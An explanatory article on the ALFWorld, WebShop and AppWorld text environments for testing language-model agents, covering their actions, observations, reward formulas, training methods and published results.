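# ALFWorld, WebShop and AppWorld: three text environments for testing language-model agents

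## What is a text environment for agents, and how is an agent scored in one?

ALFWorld, WebShop and AppWorld are simulated worlds in which researchers test language models on tasks that take many steps. The model receives a goal, such as putting a clean cup on a desk or buying a shirt in a given size, and works towards it one action at a time, whereas an ordinary test marks its answer to a question. After each action, the model reads the result as text and writes the next action. At the end, a program checks whether the model reached the goal. The cup, the shop and the app accounts exist only in software, so the model's purchases and messages don't affect anyone.

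### Observations, actions and the program in between

In an invented example, the task is to put a clean cup on the desk. The environment first describes a room with a desk, a sink and two closed cupboards. The model writes "open cupboard 1", and the environment returns text listing three plates. The model then writes "open cupboard 2" and finds a cup. It completes the task with three more commands, which take the cup, wash it at the sink and set it on the desk.

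Each returned text is an *observation* and each command an *action*. An *episode* is one run at a task, from the opening description to the end; this one lasted five steps. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, takes a closing action such as buying a product, or hits the *step limit*, which the experimenters choose. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) allowed 50 steps in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop, while *GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allowed 50 and 30. In AppWorld the agent has to declare that it has finished. Under the rules in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent that doesn't do so before the limit fails the task, regardless of what it has achieved.

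A *rollout*, or trajectory, is the record of a complete episode, with observations and actions in order. Two rollouts of the same task can differ even when they start identically, because a language model's output is usually somewhat random. Ma and colleagues therefore ran every task ten times.

A language model only produces text, so a second program has to run the loop. This program, the *harness*, writes the prompt, picks the action out of the model's reply, passes it to the environment and puts the resulting observation into the next prompt. The model and harness together make up the *agent*. In the harness used by Feng and colleagues, the prompt at every step contains the task, the number of steps taken so far, the last two observations and their corresponding actions, the current observation and all currently valid actions, followed by an instruction to reason before choosing. In one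 of their examples, the agent is at step 7 of a search for a mug, and the prompt no longer contains anything it saw in its first four steps. The same model in a harness with a longer memory would be a different agent and might well get a different score.

An agent's score is usually a *success rate*, the share of attempts that pass the environment's full completion test. WebShop also has a task score, which gives partial credit for a purchase that meets some of the customer's wishes.

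### The three environments

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turns household chores from ALFRED, an earlier collection of tasks for a simulated robot, into text games. The agent moves between pieces of furniture to find an object, often has to heat, cool or clean it, and then puts it in the right place.

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a mock online shop with 1.18 million products from amazon.com. The agent reads a customer's request, searches the shop, clicks through product pages and buys one item.

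Harsh Trivedi and colleagues published AppWorld in 2024. *Position* (2026), a paper on evolving language models, describes it as a simulation of nine everyday apps, such as Gmail, Spotify and Venmo, with the digital lives of about 100 fictitious people. The agent carries out requests by writing Python code that operates the apps.

| Environment | Year | Setting | Form of action | Form of observation | Test of success |
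|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 2020 | Rooms of a house | A short command, such as "go to fridge 1" | A sentence or two from a template | The goal condition holds in the game |
| WebShop | 2022 | An online shop | A search query or a click on a button | The text of the current page | The purchase earns the full reward of 1 |
| AppWorld | 2024 | Everyday apps and their users' data | Python code | The code's output or an error message | All unit tests for the task pass |

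Researchers often describe all three as tests of tool use, but "tool" means different things across them. The term now usually means a function outside the model that the model can call, with a name, a set of inputs and a result. The few fixed commands in ALFWorld and WebShop fit this definition only loosely. An ALFWorld agent that heats a potato uses a microwave in the story, but in the software it issues a command of the same kind as "open" or "take". WebShop has two types of action, searching and clicking.

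AppWorld offers tools in the full sense. Its apps come with 457 application programming interfaces (APIs), documented functions that let one program operate another, and a helper app called ApiDocs holds the documentation. A task needs 9.5 of these functions on average and up to 26, according to *Position*, and the output of one call is often the input to a later one. The agent has to find out which functions exist and what each requires before it can combine them. In the rollouts of Ma and colleagues, "go to" alone accounted for 41 to 60% of the steps their three models took in ALFWorld, whereas in AppWorld the models called between 173 and 227 distinct functions.

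### The same loop in symbols

The usual mathematical description of such an environment is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state of the world depends only on the present state and the action, however the world came to be in that state. "Partially observable" means that the agent does not see the state itself. Yao and colleagues define WebShop as a POMDP with six parts, (S, A, T, R, U, O), and the cup example fits the same scheme:

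- S is the set of states. A state is a full description of the world, including what lies behind closed cupboard doors.
- A is the set of actions.
- T: S × A → S is the transition function, which gives the state that follows when the agent takes an action. In WebShop it is deterministic: the same click on the same page always has the same result. A POMDP in general also allows chance to play a part.
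- R: S × A → [0, 1] is the reward function, which assigns a number to an action taken in a state.
- U is the set of instructions, here the single sentence about the cup. Textbook definitions have no such part; WebShop needs it because one shop serves thousands of different requests.
- O is the set of observations, the texts the agent actually reads.

An agent's *policy*, written π, is its way of choosing actions. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) writes the policy as π(aₜ | cₜ), the probability of action aₜ at step t given the context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), which is everything the agent has read and done so far. If the agent could see the whole state, the latest observation would be enough. Under partial observability, it also needs the earlier context. For example, a message that cupboard 2 holds a cup doesn't tell the agent what is in cupboard 1, and an agent that has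 forgotten the plates it saw there may open cupboard 1 again. A harness that keeps only two past steps makes the task harder because it replaces cₜ with its last few entries, removing earlier observations the agent may need.

Each environment hides different information from the agent. An ALFWorld agent reads only about its current location and the effect of its last action. WebShop hides the list of product attributes it uses to compute the reward. In AppWorld, the state is the data inside the apps, which the agent has to infer from what individual function calls return (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026, *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*).

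### Why the reward comes at the end

In all three environments, the task reward is zero at every step but the last. The designers wanted a score that needs no human judge, and the outcome is the part of an episode that a program could score. A few lines of code can check whether the clean cup is on the desk at the end. It is much harder to judge automatically whether opening cupboard 1 was a good move, since many routes lead to the goal and a sensible search can begin at the wrong cupboard.

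The drawback is that the reward carries little information about individual actions. *RewardFlow* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shopping agent that finds the right product but selects the wrong option. The episode fails, although most of its steps were correct. A successful episode can also contain unnecessary steps. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which actions led to the success or failure.

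A late reward can still be a graded one. AppWorld judges an episode with a set of M unit tests, small programs that each check one fact about the apps' data after the agent has finished. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, write down two ways to turn the results into a number:

partial reward = (number of tests passed) / M

all-or-nothing reward = 1 if the agent passes all M tests, otherwise 0

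An agent that passes four tests out of five scores 0.8 under the partial rule and 0 under the strict one. Under either rule, it gets its score only when the episode ends. Some researchers use both rules. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* trains the agent on the fraction of tests passed, but counts it as successful in the final evaluation only if it passes every test. Pu and colleagues object to partial credit even in training, arguing that an agent can get it for an approach that is wrong as a whole.

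### Prompted agents

Researchers run agents in these environments in two ways. In *prompting*, the model's weights stay fixed, and the model learns about the environment only from the text the harness gives it, which includes the instructions, the history and sometimes a few worked examples. The best-known pattern is ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, in which the model writes down a thought before it acts. Yao and colleagues describe this as expanding the action space from A to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible text. A thought from L doesn't change the environment or return an observation, but it is added to the context, where the model can use it at later steps. In the cup task, a useful thought would be that the cup still needs washing before it goes on the desk.

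For ALFWorld, the ReAct paper used three solved episodes for each type of task, with thoughts written in at the points where a person would plan or take stock. Each prompt contained two of the three episodes, in varying order. The comparison prompts contained the same episodes without the thoughts. With PaLM-540B, a Google model of the time, the best ReAct prompt solved 71% of the test tasks and the best action-only prompt solved 45%. The six ReAct prompts averaged 57%, so the choice and order of examples mattered a good deal, but even the weakest, at 48%, did better than the best action-only prompt.

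*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation. In its experiments, performance in ALFWorld depended on how closely the worked examples resembled the task, not on alternating thought and action, and changes as small as swapping in synonyms could disrupt the method. This is hard to reconcile with the 2022 result, because the action-only prompts contained the same example episodes. Resemblance alone therefore cannot explain the gap between them and ReAct, though it may well explain why either kind of prompt worked at all. Agents are still made to reason before acting. The harnesses of Feng and colleagues (2025) and Wang and colleagues require written reasoning at every step, whereas the original ReAct prompts for ALFWorld let the model decide when to write a thought.

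### Trained agents

*Reinforcement learning* changes the weights. The model attempts the environment's own training tasks, and an algorithm adjusts it so that the actions in well-rewarded attempts become more likely. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same task n times and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward Rᵢ with those of the group:

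Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The result Aᵢ is the attempt's *advantage*. Wang and colleagues use groups of eight attempts. Suppose two of the eight succeed with a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure has one of about −0.6. Plain GRPO applies an attempt's advantage equally to every action in it, including detours.

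If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Pu and colleagues calculate how often a group contains both successes and failures. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a hard task with p = 0.05, this is 34% with eight attempts and 81% with 32. They conclude that the remedy for a sparse reward is more attempts. A model they trained with the all-or-nothing rule reached the top of AppWorld's public leaderboard in February 2026. An agent can evidently learn from a late reward that carries little information, provided that it sometimes succeeds.

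Training on an environment's tasks can greatly raise a model's score. In the 2025 experiments of Feng and colleagues, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B solved 14.8% of ALFWorld tasks with a plain prompt and 77.6% after training with GRPO. Google's far larger Gemini-2.5-Pro, which they only prompted, solved 60.3%. Qwen had been trained on thousands of episodes with the same commands, stock phrases and six kinds of chore as the test tasks, and Gemini had not. Qwen's higher score is therefore not evidence that it is the more capable model outside ALFWorld.

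## How does ALFWorld work?

### From a simulated robot to a text game

ALFWorld takes its household tasks from *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of 8,055 demonstrations in 120 simulated rooms, with instructions written by paid workers. In ALFRED, a robot sees the room through a camera and moves in small steps such as "move ahead" and "rotate left". To pick something up, it has to mark the object's pixels in the image. A demonstration takes 50 steps on average. The neural network the researchers trained as a first attempt completed fewer than 5% of the tasks.

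A year later, Shridhar and a partly different team rebuilt the rooms as text games. They expected an agent to learn the general plan of a chore more easily in text, without having to handle camera images or collisions, and then apply it in the simulator. Text games also run faster because the computer has no images to draw. Their agents trained at 6.1 episodes per second in the text games and 0.9 in the simulator. ALFWorld includes both versions of each room, but most tests of language models use only the text games, which researchers can install without the simulator.

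The games run on TextWorld, an engine that Côté, Kádár and colleagues introduced in *TextWorld* (2018) for training agents on text adventures, computer games in which a player types commands and reads what happens. A shared description of each room keeps the game and the simulator aligned, so a mug that is in the microwave in the simulator is also there in the game. The description uses the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a notation that *PDDL* introduced for a 1998 contest between planning programs. Green explains in *PDDL 1.2* that a PDDL description has two parts. The domain file holds the general rules, such as what opening a door requires and changes, and the problem file holds the objects, starting situation and goal of a particular case. ALFRED's makers had already used PDDL to plan their demonstrations, so the ALFWorld team could build each game from the same kind of description.

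### Facts, rules and templates

Inside the game, the state of the world is a set of facts. Shridhar and colleagues give the example of a player standing at a closed microwave with a mug in it:

- at(player, microwave)
- in(mug, microwave)
- closed(microwave)
- openable(microwave)

The command "open microwave" replaces closed(microwave) with open(microwave) and does not change the other three facts. A planning program called Fast Downward keeps the set of facts up to date.

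Each command has a rule that lists the facts it needs and the facts it changes. In the original engine of Côté and colleagues, the rule for opening a container is, in simplified notation:

at(player, room) and at(container, room) and closed(container) → open(container)

If all the facts on the left of the rule are true, the engine removes closed(container), adds open(container) and keeps the two facts about location. ALFWorld's rules have the same form, except that the player must be at the particular piece of furniture, not just in the room.

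The engine can also compare every rule with the current facts to work out which commands would succeed at that moment. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) lists these commands for the first step of a game whose goal is "put a mug in desk". The list has 20 entries: a "go to" command for each of the 18 places in the room, plus "look" and "inventory". The agent can't take the mug yet because it isn't standing where the mug is.

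The goal is a set of facts as well, and the game ends when all of them hold.

A text generator turns the facts into observations. It picks a template to suit the last command and fills in the names. An "open" command, for example, can produce the reply "You open the microwave 1. In it, you see a mug 1." The templates don't mention the contents of a closed microwave, so the mug doesn't appear in the text until the agent opens the door. The games' odd English, with goals like "put a mug in desk" and objects like "toiletpaperhanger 1", comes from the templates and the simulator's labels.

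### The commands

In ALFWorld, a *receptacle* is anything that can hold an object, such as a shelf or a fridge. Most commands name an object, a receptacle or both.

| Command | What must hold beforehand | What the reply contains |
|---|---|---|
| go to drawer 5 | The room has a drawer 5 | The visible objects there, or the news that it is closed |
| open drawer 5 | The agent is there and the drawer is closed | The contents |
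| close drawer 5 | The agent is there and the drawer is open | A confirmation |
| take cloth 1 from countertop 1 | The agent and the cloth are there, and the agent carries nothing | A confirmation |
| put cloth 1 in/on shelf 2 | The agent is there and carries the cloth | A confirmation |
| clean, heat or cool an object with a receptacle | The agent carries the object and is at a sink, microwave or fridge | A confirmation |
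| use desklamp 1 | The agent is at the lamp | A confirmation that the lamp is on |
| examine, look, inventory | Little or nothing | A description of a thing, the surroundings or what the agent carries |

According to the prompt in *TRAD* (2024), an agent can open only cabinets, drawers, fridges, safes and microwaves. The wording of the commands has changed slightly over the years. The prompt in *AutoContext* (2025) still uses "put", while those in *CAST* (2026) and *Cortex* (2026) use "move", as in "move cloth 1 to shelf 2". Both commands perform the same action, but an agent that has learned "put" from worked examples may write commands that the newer version of the game rejects.

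When a command fails, the game prints "Nothing happens". The agent gets the same message for misspelling a name, heating a potato it isn't carrying or closing a drawer that is already closed, so it has to work out the reason itself.

Some harnesses partly explain why actions fail. The prompt in *Cortex* tells the model that the reply means its last action was invalid and that it should try other options. *WALL-E 2.0* (2025) uses explicit rules to predict failure, such as that "put" fails if the object is not in hand or the agent is not at the target. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) includes such conditions in its command documentation, with lines like "Clean an object you carry with a basin you are at." This leaves the agent less to discover than if it were given only the word "clean".

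### Six kinds of chore

| Type | Example of a goal | Training tasks | Seen rooms | Unseen rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | Put a plate on the coffee table | 790 | 35 | 24 |
| Examine in light | Examine a book under the lamp | 308 | 13 | 18 |
| Clean and place | Clean the knife and put it in the drawer | 650 | 27 | 31 |
| Heat and place | Heat a mug and put it on the coffee table | 459 | 16 | 23 |
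| Cool and place | Put a cool bottle on the countertop | 533 | 25 | 21 |
| Pick two and place | Put two pencils in the drawer | 813 | 24 | 17 |
| All | | 3,553 | 140 | 134 |

The agent can carry only one object at a time, so a task with two pencils usually takes two trips. In an "Examine in light" task, the agent has to hold an object and switch on a lamp. This is the only task type in which it doesn't have to put anything down. In an example from Shridhar and colleagues, the goal is to examine an alarm clock with the desk lamp, and the agent wins by writing "use desklamp 1". An agent that takes the goal literally and writes "examine alarmclock 2" leaves the lamp off and doesn't win.

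The type of task largely determines the plan. To produce training examples, the team wrote a rule-based program that works through a list of subgoals for each type. For heating, it finds the object, picks it up, finds the microwave, heats the object, finds the destination and puts the object there. The researchers say such a program is relatively straightforward to design for the text games. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) notes that the category "heat-and-place" by itself determines the action "go to microwave". Heating tasks differ mostly in the room and the place where the object is hidden.

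One of the two test sets uses familiar rooms, and the other uses new ones. A *seen* task repeats a combination of chore, object, destination and room from the training set, but changes where the objects are and how many there are. For example, a room that had three pencils in a drawer during training might have two on a shelf. An *unseen* task takes place in a room that appears in no training game, with different furniture and a different layout, although the agent may have encountered the same object and destination before. The unseen set is probably less varied than its 134 tasks suggest, because they appear to come from ALFRED's own unseen validation set, for which Shridhar, Han and colleagues reserved only four rooms.

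The distinction between seen and unseen rooms matters most for agents trained on the games. A model that works from a prompt alone has not trained in any of the rooms, so a gap between its scores on the two sets would have to come from the particular tasks and rooms in each set.

Shridhar and colleagues already used the 50-step limit in their experiments. An agent that searches sensibly needs far fewer steps, but a poor search or a repeated mistake can use up all 50. In *StateAct*, Rozanov and Rei (2024) measured an average of 31.5 steps per task for a ReAct agent and 19.1 for their own agent, which restates the goal at every step.

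### One episode, step by step

Shridhar and colleagues print a complete game with the goal "put a clean cloth in bathtubbasin". The opening text lists 17 places, among them six drawers, two sinks, a countertop, a toilet and the bath. It doesn't mention a cloth. The player then wins in nine commands:

1. **Go to drawer 5.** The player has to guess where a cloth might be, and a bathroom drawer is a reasonable place to start. The reply states that the drawer is closed.
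2. **Open drawer 5.** This step requires knowing that a closed drawer may have something in it. The drawer contains only a candle.
3. **Close drawer 5.** The goal doesn't require this, so the command is wasted.
4. **Go to countertop 1.** Drawer 5 is now ruled out, and the player has to remember that. The countertop has two cloths on it, along with a soap bottle and another candle.
5. **Take cloth 1 from countertop 1.** Either cloth would do, since the goal asks for any clean cloth.
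6. **Go to sinkbasin 1.** The goal doesn't mention a sink. The player has to know what a sink is for, and that the washing should come before the delivery.
7. **Clean cloth 1 with sinkbasin 1.** The game now records the cloth as clean.
8. **Go to bathtubbasin 1.** The goal names this place. A bar of soap is already lying there, which makes no difference.
9. **Put cloth 1 in/on bathtubbasin 1.** Both parts of the goal now hold, and the game replies "You won!"

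A player of this game draws on knowledge of where objects tend to be, what things are for and which steps must come before others. A mistake about the order is easy to repair. If the player delivered the dirty cloth first, the game would continue, and the player would have to pick the cloth up again, wash it and bring it back, which would add three commands.

ALFRED's designers used common sense to restrict where objects can start. For instance, a fork can start in a drawer, but an apple can't. A language model trained on a lot of text about kitchens and bathrooms can therefore make good guesses about where to look. It may know that cloths are often in drawers, but it can't know from general knowledge which of six drawers to open, so it has to search them systematically. Going to and opening all six would take twelve commands, more than the whole printed game.

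### BUTLER, the first agent

Shridhar and colleagues trained the first ALFWorld agent, a neural network called BUTLER. Its text-game component writes commands piece by piece instead of choosing them from a list. The team first tried reinforcement learning, with a reward for completing the task, but made no meaningful progress because an untrained network produces random words, which almost never form a valid command, let alone a series of commands that earns a reward. Feng and colleagues later succeeded with reinforcement learning, starting from a language model that could already write sensible commands.

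The team then trained BUTLER to imitate the rule-based program, which supplied the correct command at every step of the training games. At first the program also made the moves, but BUTLER gradually took over. BUTLER therefore also learned what to do in situations caused by its own mistakes, which perfect demonstrations would not have included.

A single BUTLER trained on all six types of task completed 40% of the tasks in seen rooms and 37% in unseen rooms, though another table in the same paper gives 35% for unseen rooms. Whenever a command failed, BUTLER used *beam search*, a way of generating several likely sentences at once, to produce alternatives, and tried up to five of them in order until one worked. Without beam search, it completed only 19% of the tasks in seen rooms and 22% in unseen rooms. The reply "Nothing happens" gives no hint about what went wrong, and a network that always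 writes its most probable command tends to repeat the one that failed. A network trained only on recorded demonstrations, also without beam search, completed 10% and 9%.

The team also trained separate versions of BUTLER, each on a single type of task. In unseen rooms, these completed all of the cooling tasks and 74% of the heating tasks, but only 24% of the tasks with two objects. These percentages come from small samples, with 21 unseen cooling tasks and 17 with two objects. For each type, the researchers did eight training runs and reported the one that did best on the training games.

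### What the text version leaves out

An ALFWorld agent has to search a room, remember what it has found, apply everyday knowledge and carry out steps in a workable order. It doesn't need to recognise anything by sight, because the replies give the correct name and number of every visible object. It also doesn't need to find its way around, because "go to" takes it straight to any place in the room.

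A single command can also stand for several physical actions. To heat a mug in ALFRED, the robot has to put it into the microwave and switch the microwave on. In the text game, "heat mug 1 with microwave 1" is enough, and the agent's prompt in *O3D* (2023) includes an instruction not to open the microwave first.

Object size and available space have almost no effect in the text game. Shridhar and colleagues note that it may let an agent put a large pot into a microwave that is too small for it in the simulator. An agent can also put an object on a crowded shelf.

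ALFWorld also omits ALFRED's tasks that involve slicing food or using a portable container, such as a bowl. Slicing is the clearest example of a mistake that can't be undone. If a robot in ALFRED has to put a clean, whole apple in the fridge and slices the only apple in the room, it can no longer complete the task. In the text game, an agent can reverse or repair almost anything it does, so a mistake usually just uses up a few of its 50 steps.

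The goals are also worded more simply. ALFWorld's standard goals come from templates, two for each type of task, whereas workers described ALFRED's tasks in their own words. Those descriptions contain 66 verbs and 189 nouns that the templates lack. An agent given the standard goals never has to work out that a "rag" is a cloth or that "chill" means "cool".

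## How does WebShop work?

A WebShop agent constantly has to match different words for the same thing, whereas an ALFWorld agent never has to work out that a "rag" is a cloth. Paid workers wrote WebShop's shopping requests in their own words, and sellers on amazon.com wrote the product pages. Yao and colleagues copied 1,181,436 products from the site in five categories: fashion, make-up, electronics, furniture and food. Each product's text averages 263 words, and there are 842,849 differently worded options, such as sizes and colours. An agent looking for a window shade "66 inches in width" may have to click a button that reads 66"w x 66"h.

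### Pages and actions

The shop has four types of page. The search page has a search bar, and the results page lists the products a search returns. Clicking a product opens its item page, which shows the title, price and options. From there the agent can open item-detail pages with longer descriptions.

| Action | Available on | Leads to |
|---|---|---|
| search[query] | Search page | Results page |
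| choose[Back to search] | All other pages | Search page |
| choose[Prev/Next page] | Results page | Another page of results |
| choose[product title] | Results page | Item page |
| choose[option] | Item page | The same page, with the option selected |
| choose[Description] or choose[Overview] | Item page | Item-detail page |
| choose[Previous] | Item-detail page | Item page |
| choose[Buy] | Item page | End of the episode |

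The agent can type a query only on the search page, so it must return there to try another. It can't undo a hasty purchase, though it can correct most mistakes in ALFWorld.

The search engine uses BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by how many of the query's words they contain, with more weight for rare words and less for matches in long texts. Because it compares only words, a search for "rug" can miss a product that the seller calls a carpet. The same query always returns the same 50 products, ten to a page. Some harnesses show fewer at a time. *ADaPT* (2023) notes that the agent in the ReAct experiments saw only the top three.

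When Yao and colleagues used the whole request as the query, the product the worker had described appeared on the first page nearly a third of the time. More than half the time, it wasn't among the 50 results. Another product might have met the request just as well, but an agent often needs a better query than the request itself.

The shop has two display modes. HTML mode produces ordinary web pages with pictures, for people using a browser. Simple mode reduces each page to text with marked buttons, and the team trained and tested all its agents in this mode. One such page appears in *webshop state reward pairs*, a dataset of recorded item pages and their rewards. It shows the request for a fast 32 GB flash drive, followed by buttons for five sizes and two colours, the seller's title, a price of $21.92, and buttons for the description, features, reviews and purchase. A short program can convert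 real web pages into the same format, so the team could also try its agents on the live Amazon and eBay sites.

The reviews button was added later. Yang (2023), in *Learning Language through Interactions with the Digital World*, asked 75 people what useful information the shop lacked, and they mentioned customer ratings and reviews 53 times.

Yao and colleagues show two attempts to fill a request for white blackout shades that are 66 inches wide, 66 inches high and easy to install. A human shopper first searched using most of the request's wording, opened one product and went back. The shopper then searched for "66 x 66 blackout shades", which is closer to how sellers write sizes. The shopper opened another product, selected the right size and a white blackout version, and bought it, taking eight actions in all and earning the full reward of 1. One of the team's trained agents searched for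 shades 65 inches wide, opened a product and bought it without selecting any options. It took three actions and earned 0.2.

### Requests and hidden attributes

To write a request, a worker looked at a product's title, category, options and *attributes*, which are short phrases describing its properties, such as "waterproof" or "long lasting". The worker then described the product to an imaginary shopping assistant, mentioning at least one attribute and one option, and ticked the ones mentioned. The ticked items form a checklist, hidden from the agent, for calculating the reward. The team collected 12,087 requests, averaging 16 words each, and reserved 500 for testing.

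The shop's code sets the price limit. The original version draws prices and price limits at random each time the shop starts (*Repairs for Whom?*, 2026), so the same request may have a different limit in another run. To make tests repeatable, *Repairs for Whom?* fixes the random draws in advance, while *ExpeL* (2023) replaces them with the average of the range.

To choose the attributes, the researchers first used a program to score every two-word phrase in the titles and descriptions of each product category with TF-IDF, which favours phrases that are frequent in some texts but rare in most. They then read the top 200 phrases in each category and kept those that describe what a product is, what it has or what it is good for. For example, they kept "dry skin", since a cream can be good for dry skin, but rejected "men women" as meaningless and "hair color" as not specific enough. This left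 670 attributes, with an average of about three per product.

A phrase can appear often in sellers' text without being something a customer would ask for. In one of the WebShop prompts used by Feng and colleagues, the customer requests a men's tuxedo shirt with "polyester heathers, heathers cotton, cotton heather, needle sleeve", among other things. "Needle sleeve" is evidently part of "double-needle sleeve", a type of stitching, and the heather phrases look like fragments of a list of fabrics. The whole request reads like a filled-in template rather than a sentence written by a worker. A person would struggle to say what this customer wants, but an agent may do quite well by copying the phrases into the search bar, because the search engine looks for the same words that the program took from the sellers' text.

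Some options have the opposite fault of being too specific. In *webshop state reward pairs*, one customer wants window film in "the color 91768059675860000", presumably a code the seller entered in the colour field. WebShop's designers acknowledge that an agent can use such an option to find the product and ignore the rest of the request.

### The reward formula

A purchase earns a reward between 0 and 1:

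r = r_type × (|U_att ∩ Y_att| + |U_opt ∩ Y_opt| + 1[y_price ≤ u_price]) / (|U_att| + |U_opt| + 1)

U_att and U_opt are the attributes and options on the customer's checklist, and Y_att and Y_opt are those of the purchase. The sign ∩ means "in both", and the vertical bars count the items in a set. 1[y_price ≤ u_price] equals 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 if it isn't. The fraction is the share of the customer's conditions that the purchase meets. The factor r_type, also between 0 and 1, reduces the reward if the purchase is the wrong kind of product.

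Yao and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants black-and-blue sneakers that are "good in rain weather", with "puffy soles", for less than 90 dollars. The checklist has two attributes, "waterproof" and "soft sole", and one option, the colour black and blue. With the price limit, that makes four conditions. Some possible purchases would score as follows:

| Purchase | Attributes | Option | Price | r_type | Reward |
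|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterproof, soft-soled sneakers in black and blue, $80 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4/4 = 1 |
| The same sneakers in red, $80 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Soft-soled red sneakers that aren't waterproof, $80 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| A waterproof phone case in black and blue, $20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The task score is an average, in which the waterproof red sneakers count as 75. The success rate counts only purchases with a reward of 1, so the sneakers add nothing to it. An agent that always made this kind of mistake would have a task score of 75 and a success rate of zero. An agent that bought exactly the right thing half the time and nothing otherwise would have a task score of 50 and a success rate of 50%.

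A purchase can earn the full reward without being the exact product that the worker described. Many shirts satisfy a customer who wants a red shirt, and any of them can earn the full reward. In *webshop state reward pairs*, a customer wants women's shoes with rubber soles in size seven and a half for less than 40 dollars. A pair of sneakers earned the full reward of 1, although its title scored only 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well it matched the original product's title.

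### The type factor

Very different products can share attributes and options. Butter and plant-based meat may both be "cruelty-free" and "non-GMO" and come in packs of two, so without r_type an agent could earn the full reward for buying butter when the customer wanted the plant-based meat.

According to *ShopSimulator* (2026), which follows WebShop's code, r_type is 1 if at least one of three conditions holds:

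- The same search term brought both products into the catalogue when the team collected it.
- Their category paths on Amazon have at least two levels in common.
- More than 0.2 of the keywords in their titles overlap.

Otherwise it is 0.5. A title overlap below 0.1 lowers it to 0.1, and no overlap lowers it to 0. The formula in the 2022 paper differs and appears to contain a misprint, since it would give 0.5 to products that match well in title and category and 1 to some that match less well. The recorded rewards agree with the code. For example, a pair of lounge pants with a matching category and a perfect title match has a factor of 1.

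The test is lenient because one match out of three is enough. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) shows the grading of a purchase that failed the search-term test but passed the category test, and so received the full type factor. The purchase met half of the requested attributes, none of the options and the price limit, for a reward of 0.4. These figures fit a request with two attributes and two options, which would give (1 + 0 + 1) / 5.

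### Partial credit and careless shopping

An agent can earn a lot of partial credit with little skill. *ADaPT* tested a program that types the request into the search bar and buys the first available product. The program scored 58.3, although its success rate was the lowest in the comparison. A more careful agent that finds no suitable product and buys nothing gets 0 for the episode, which lowers its task score but doesn't affect its success rate. *ADaPT* therefore argues for using the success rate as the main measure.

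The same reasoning applies to training. *VH-GPO* (2026) trains its agent with an all-or-nothing reward and keeps the partial score only for reporting results.

### Errors in the reward

The original reward gives credit for an attribute or option only if the wording matches exactly. For example, a shopper looking for something "lightweight" gets no credit for that attribute if the product is listed as "light weight" or "easy to carry". To see how much this matters, the WebShop team rescored 200 purchases by hand, using the same formula but accepting synonyms and close variants. The mean score rose from 81.5 to 89.9 for expert shoppers, but only from 74.9 to 76.3 for average shoppers. The experts were probably better at finding suitable products whose sellers had used different words.

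Yang then wrote a revised reward that matches many synonyms and searches the whole product text. It scored the expert purchases at 87.7, much closer to the human scorers' figure, but still missed some equivalents, such as "three" and "3". The original reward is still in use, and *Repairs for Whom?* ran the 2022 code unmodified.

The rescoring only relaxed the matching rules, so it wasn't suited to finding purchases that had earned too much. Some rewards are too high and others are too low. In *webshop state reward pairs*, a customer wanted a large "o neck" blouse, and a top with "V Neck" in its title earned the full reward. The neckline was probably not on the checklist. Another customer wanted certified organic groceries in the flavour "cacao bits". A packet of organic cacao nibs, which the seller also described as "Cacao Bean Bits", earned credit only for its price.

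Scoring errors can make up a large part of an agent's apparent failures. *LASER* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined 30 failed WebShop episodes of a GPT-4 agent. In nine, the researchers judged that the purchase met the request, but it didn't earn the full reward. In 12, the search had turned up no suitable product, and in the other nine the agent had made a real mistake about the details. The sample is small, but if 30% of all the agent's failures were scoring errors, its success rate of 50% should have been about 65%. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found a smaller problem when it audited failures in five other benchmarks, where 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong.

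### The results of 2022

Yao and colleagues compared three kinds of agent with human shoppers on the 500 test requests. The simplest agent followed a fixed rule. It searched for the exact text of the request, opened the first result and bought it without selecting options.

The second agent learned by imitation from 1,012 human shopping sessions. It used two language models that were small by today's standards. BART wrote the search queries, and BERT chose which button to click. For the third agent, the team trained BERT further with reinforcement learning, using the shop's partial-credit reward. They kept BART fixed because they feared that reinforcement learning would spoil its language, and it supplied ten queries to choose from.

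| Shopper | Task score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 45.6 | 9.6% |
| Imitation learning | 59.9 | 29.1% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 62.4 | 28.7% |
| Average human shoppers | 75.5 | 50.0% |
| Human experts | 82.1 | 59.6% |

The experts were the seven best of 13 workers whom the team had trained for the task, but individual success rates still ranged from 10% to 69.5%. Yang attributes many human failures to impatience. One worker who was supposed to find a stained-glass wall lamp with a bronze finish searched once, opened a lamp, picked a size and bought it, for a reward of 0.33. A program that knew the hidden answers and tried every option earned full reward on about 85% of the requests. A shopper can therefore do better than the experts' 59.6%, which also reflects how patient the workers were and how literally the reward compares words.

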